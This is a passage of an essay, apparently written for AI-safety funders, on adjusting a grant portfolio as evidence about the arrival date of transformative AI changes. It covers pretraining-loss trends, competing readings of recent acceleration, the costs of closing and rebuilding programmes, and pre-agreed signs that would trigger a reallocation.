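The newest evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of loss for 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast.

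This is some evidence for earlier arrival, because loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). But it doesn't mean arrival is seven times as close, because nobody knows what loss corresponds to transformative AI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.

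Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. Anyone relying on it would have missed most of the progress in that time, and might now overestimate progress instead. The loss data show a sharp break that two broad capability indices don't, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain the difference, METR hypothesises that models vary in how well they use longer outputs.

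The break may have a more mundane explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that the test sample is small.

Anthropic's acceleration can be disputed in a similar way. In a November comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, at different times, and AI need not be accelerating its own development. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration in three of four measures and also attributes it to reasoning models.

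How far a funder should shift towards early arrival depends on which reading is right. Suppose transformative AI was four years away at the old speed. A catch-up worth one year of progress leaves three years, a lasting doubling of speed leaves two, and a self-reinforcing speed-up leaves less than two. Even the sceptical readings bring the date forward, so some shift seems justified. Another year of data from several companies would help to settle which reading is right.

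### What a funder can change quickly

A funder can spend its reserves within days and reconsider a one-year grant at renewal. It can also shorten its own procedures; a typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. But nobody can create a research field, a trusted institution or an experienced researcher within months, and a funder that abandons one may not get it back.

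Suppose a training institute costs $2 million a year to keep open and $10 million to rebuild. Closing it for two years avoids $4 million in running costs, so closure saves money on average only if the chance of wanting the institute back is below 40%. The threshold should be even lower, because rebuilding would also take years.

It therefore makes sense to keep slow programmes fairly steady and adjust mainly with reserves and short grants. This works only if enough of the budget is flexible. Suppose long commitments take up 60% of a budget, and 40% of that committed money goes to work aimed at early arrival. Even if the funder gives all its flexible money to such work, the early share of the whole budget can reach at most 64%.

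### A fixed split, a moving split or agreed signs

A fixed split gives grantees stability and keeps the funder from reacting to noise. A split that follows the forecasts reflects the latest evidence, but every change of direction is disruptive. A third option is for the funder to decide in advance which signs would lead it to change the split, and otherwise leave the split alone.

Under logarithmic returns, small errors in the split waste little of a funder's budget. Suppose a funder gives 40% of its budget to early arrival and the rest to later arrival, and nobody else is working on either. The table shows how much of its budget the funder effectively wastes if the weight of early arrival (probability times leverage) rises and it keeps the same split.

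| New weight of early arrival | Gap from the current split | Share of the budget effectively wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 2% |
| 60% | 20 points | 8% |
| 80% | 40 points | 28% |

Moving money to close a 10-point gap is worthwhile only if the disruption costs less than about 2% of the budget, but ignoring a 40-point gap is very expensive. This favours changing the split in response to agreed signs over both alternatives, provided that only large changes trigger the signs.

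A useful sign of when transformative AI will arrive looks different if arrival is near than if it isn't. Benchmark scores often fail this test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to come late, because they think benchmarks are weak evidence of it. High scores should hardly change that person's mind. Benchmarks are also becoming less informative because the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

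How much AI speeds up programmers is closer to what matters. Kokotajlo's median inputs to the AI Futures Project's August model were that AI made coding at the leading companies twice as fast, that the amount by which this speed-up exceeded 1 doubled every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponded to a speed-up of 20 times. These inputs imply a speed-up of about 6.3 times in August 2027 and full automation around May 2028. If the speed-up had reached only 3 times by August 2027, and the excess over 1 then kept doubling every year, full automation would come around November 2030. The November forecasts have superseded his inputs, but a funder can use the same method to turn any forecast into a prediction it can check within a year.

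A team that adjusts its split according to how much AI speeds up work must choose its measure beforehand. Otherwise, colleagues who disagree about arrival dates could each cite the number they prefer. An April survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average speed-up of 4 times, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low.

The thresholds and changes below are illustrations. "Points" are percentage points of the flexible budget.

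| Sign | Agreed change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| By August 2027, AI makes coding at a leading company more than 6 times as fast | 20 points towards early arrival | Staff may overestimate the effect |
| The tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and Google lengthen as fast as benchmark trends predict | 20 points towards early arrival | Companies may stop publishing the data |
| Loss keeps falling at the new rate for another year at two companies | 10 points towards early arrival | Loss leaves out reinforcement learning |
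| Governments enforce a halt to frontier training | 20 points towards middle and late arrival | The halt may be short |
| 2028 ends without automated AI research | Recalculate all the weights | The funder may ignore evidence of fast progress |

Evidence from tasks inside OpenAI currently suggests later arrival dates for transformative AI. Naam finds that the lengths of these tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

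Companies could game a published measure if regulators used it to limit them. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that a developer could build an extremely capable model that scored badly on loss because it never used the letter Z. Companies have little reason to do this if funders only watch the number, but a legal limit on loss would make loss a less reliable measure for everyone, including funders.

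No list of signs will be complete. A list written in August, for example, could not have included OpenAI's loss record, which the company first published in November. The funder should therefore allow an unscheduled review when important evidence appears, but ask for a written explanation of why that evidence outweighs the agreed signs.

### Adjusting too much

Changing the split often wastes people's time. If a new team needs a year to become productive and its funder changes direction every 18 months, only a third of its time is productive. Good staff, who are hard to replace, may also leave for jobs that don't depend on the next forecast.

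A funder that follows several forecasts may have less independent evidence than it thinks, because forecasters sometimes rely on one another. Kwa built his model on the AI Futures Project's, and Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt when he chose his five-month doubling time. If ten funders respond to the same update, they may all stop funding the same slow programme in the same quarter, even though each would have continued had it known the others were withdrawing. Funders could prevent some of this by staggering their reviews or telling one another before they withdraw.

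### Adjusting too little

If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a funder that reviews its split every December could hold its next review after a superhuman AI researcher exists. A funder that decided to act in March and took six months to hire would have three months left in the year. It would also have spent 2027 paying for PhD students who had barely started.

Reserves solve this problem only if someone has decided how to use them. A funder can investigate emergency grants now, agree on budgets with the recipients, and authorise a named person to release the money if a sign of early arrival appears. If none appears, the funder has lost some staff time and can spend the money on something else. The preparation seems worth that time even for someone who thinks transformative AI has only a 10% chance of arriving in 2027.

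### When a named year passes quietly

Ord warns that if a predicted year passes without incident, the public may dismiss the people who named it, or their whole community. He expects some of this in 2027, because the *AI 2027* scenario is widely known and many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and their medians were somewhat later. Some newspapers still compared the old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated how far the forecast had slipped.

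Anthropic has taken a similar risk by predicting extremely powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecast that events would clearly falsify the prediction by mid-2027. Recent progress makes that outcome less certain, but a company that is right about the direction of AI progress can still lose credibility if its prediction is two years early.

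Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. A funder can ask its grantees to use ranges like this, and to explain why a 20% chance of arrival by 2029 would justify their work. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2030, a project that made its case this way wouldn't look foolish, because that was the more likely outcome.

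The portfolio can also limit the damage when someone names a year and is wrong. If every organisation that officials trust has predicted transformative AI by 2027 and it doesn't arrive, those organisations could all lose credibility at once. A funder can reduce that risk by supporting some groups whose public arguments don't depend on a date, such as incident investigators or security engineers, and by letting them make their own case rather than endorse other groups' forecasts.
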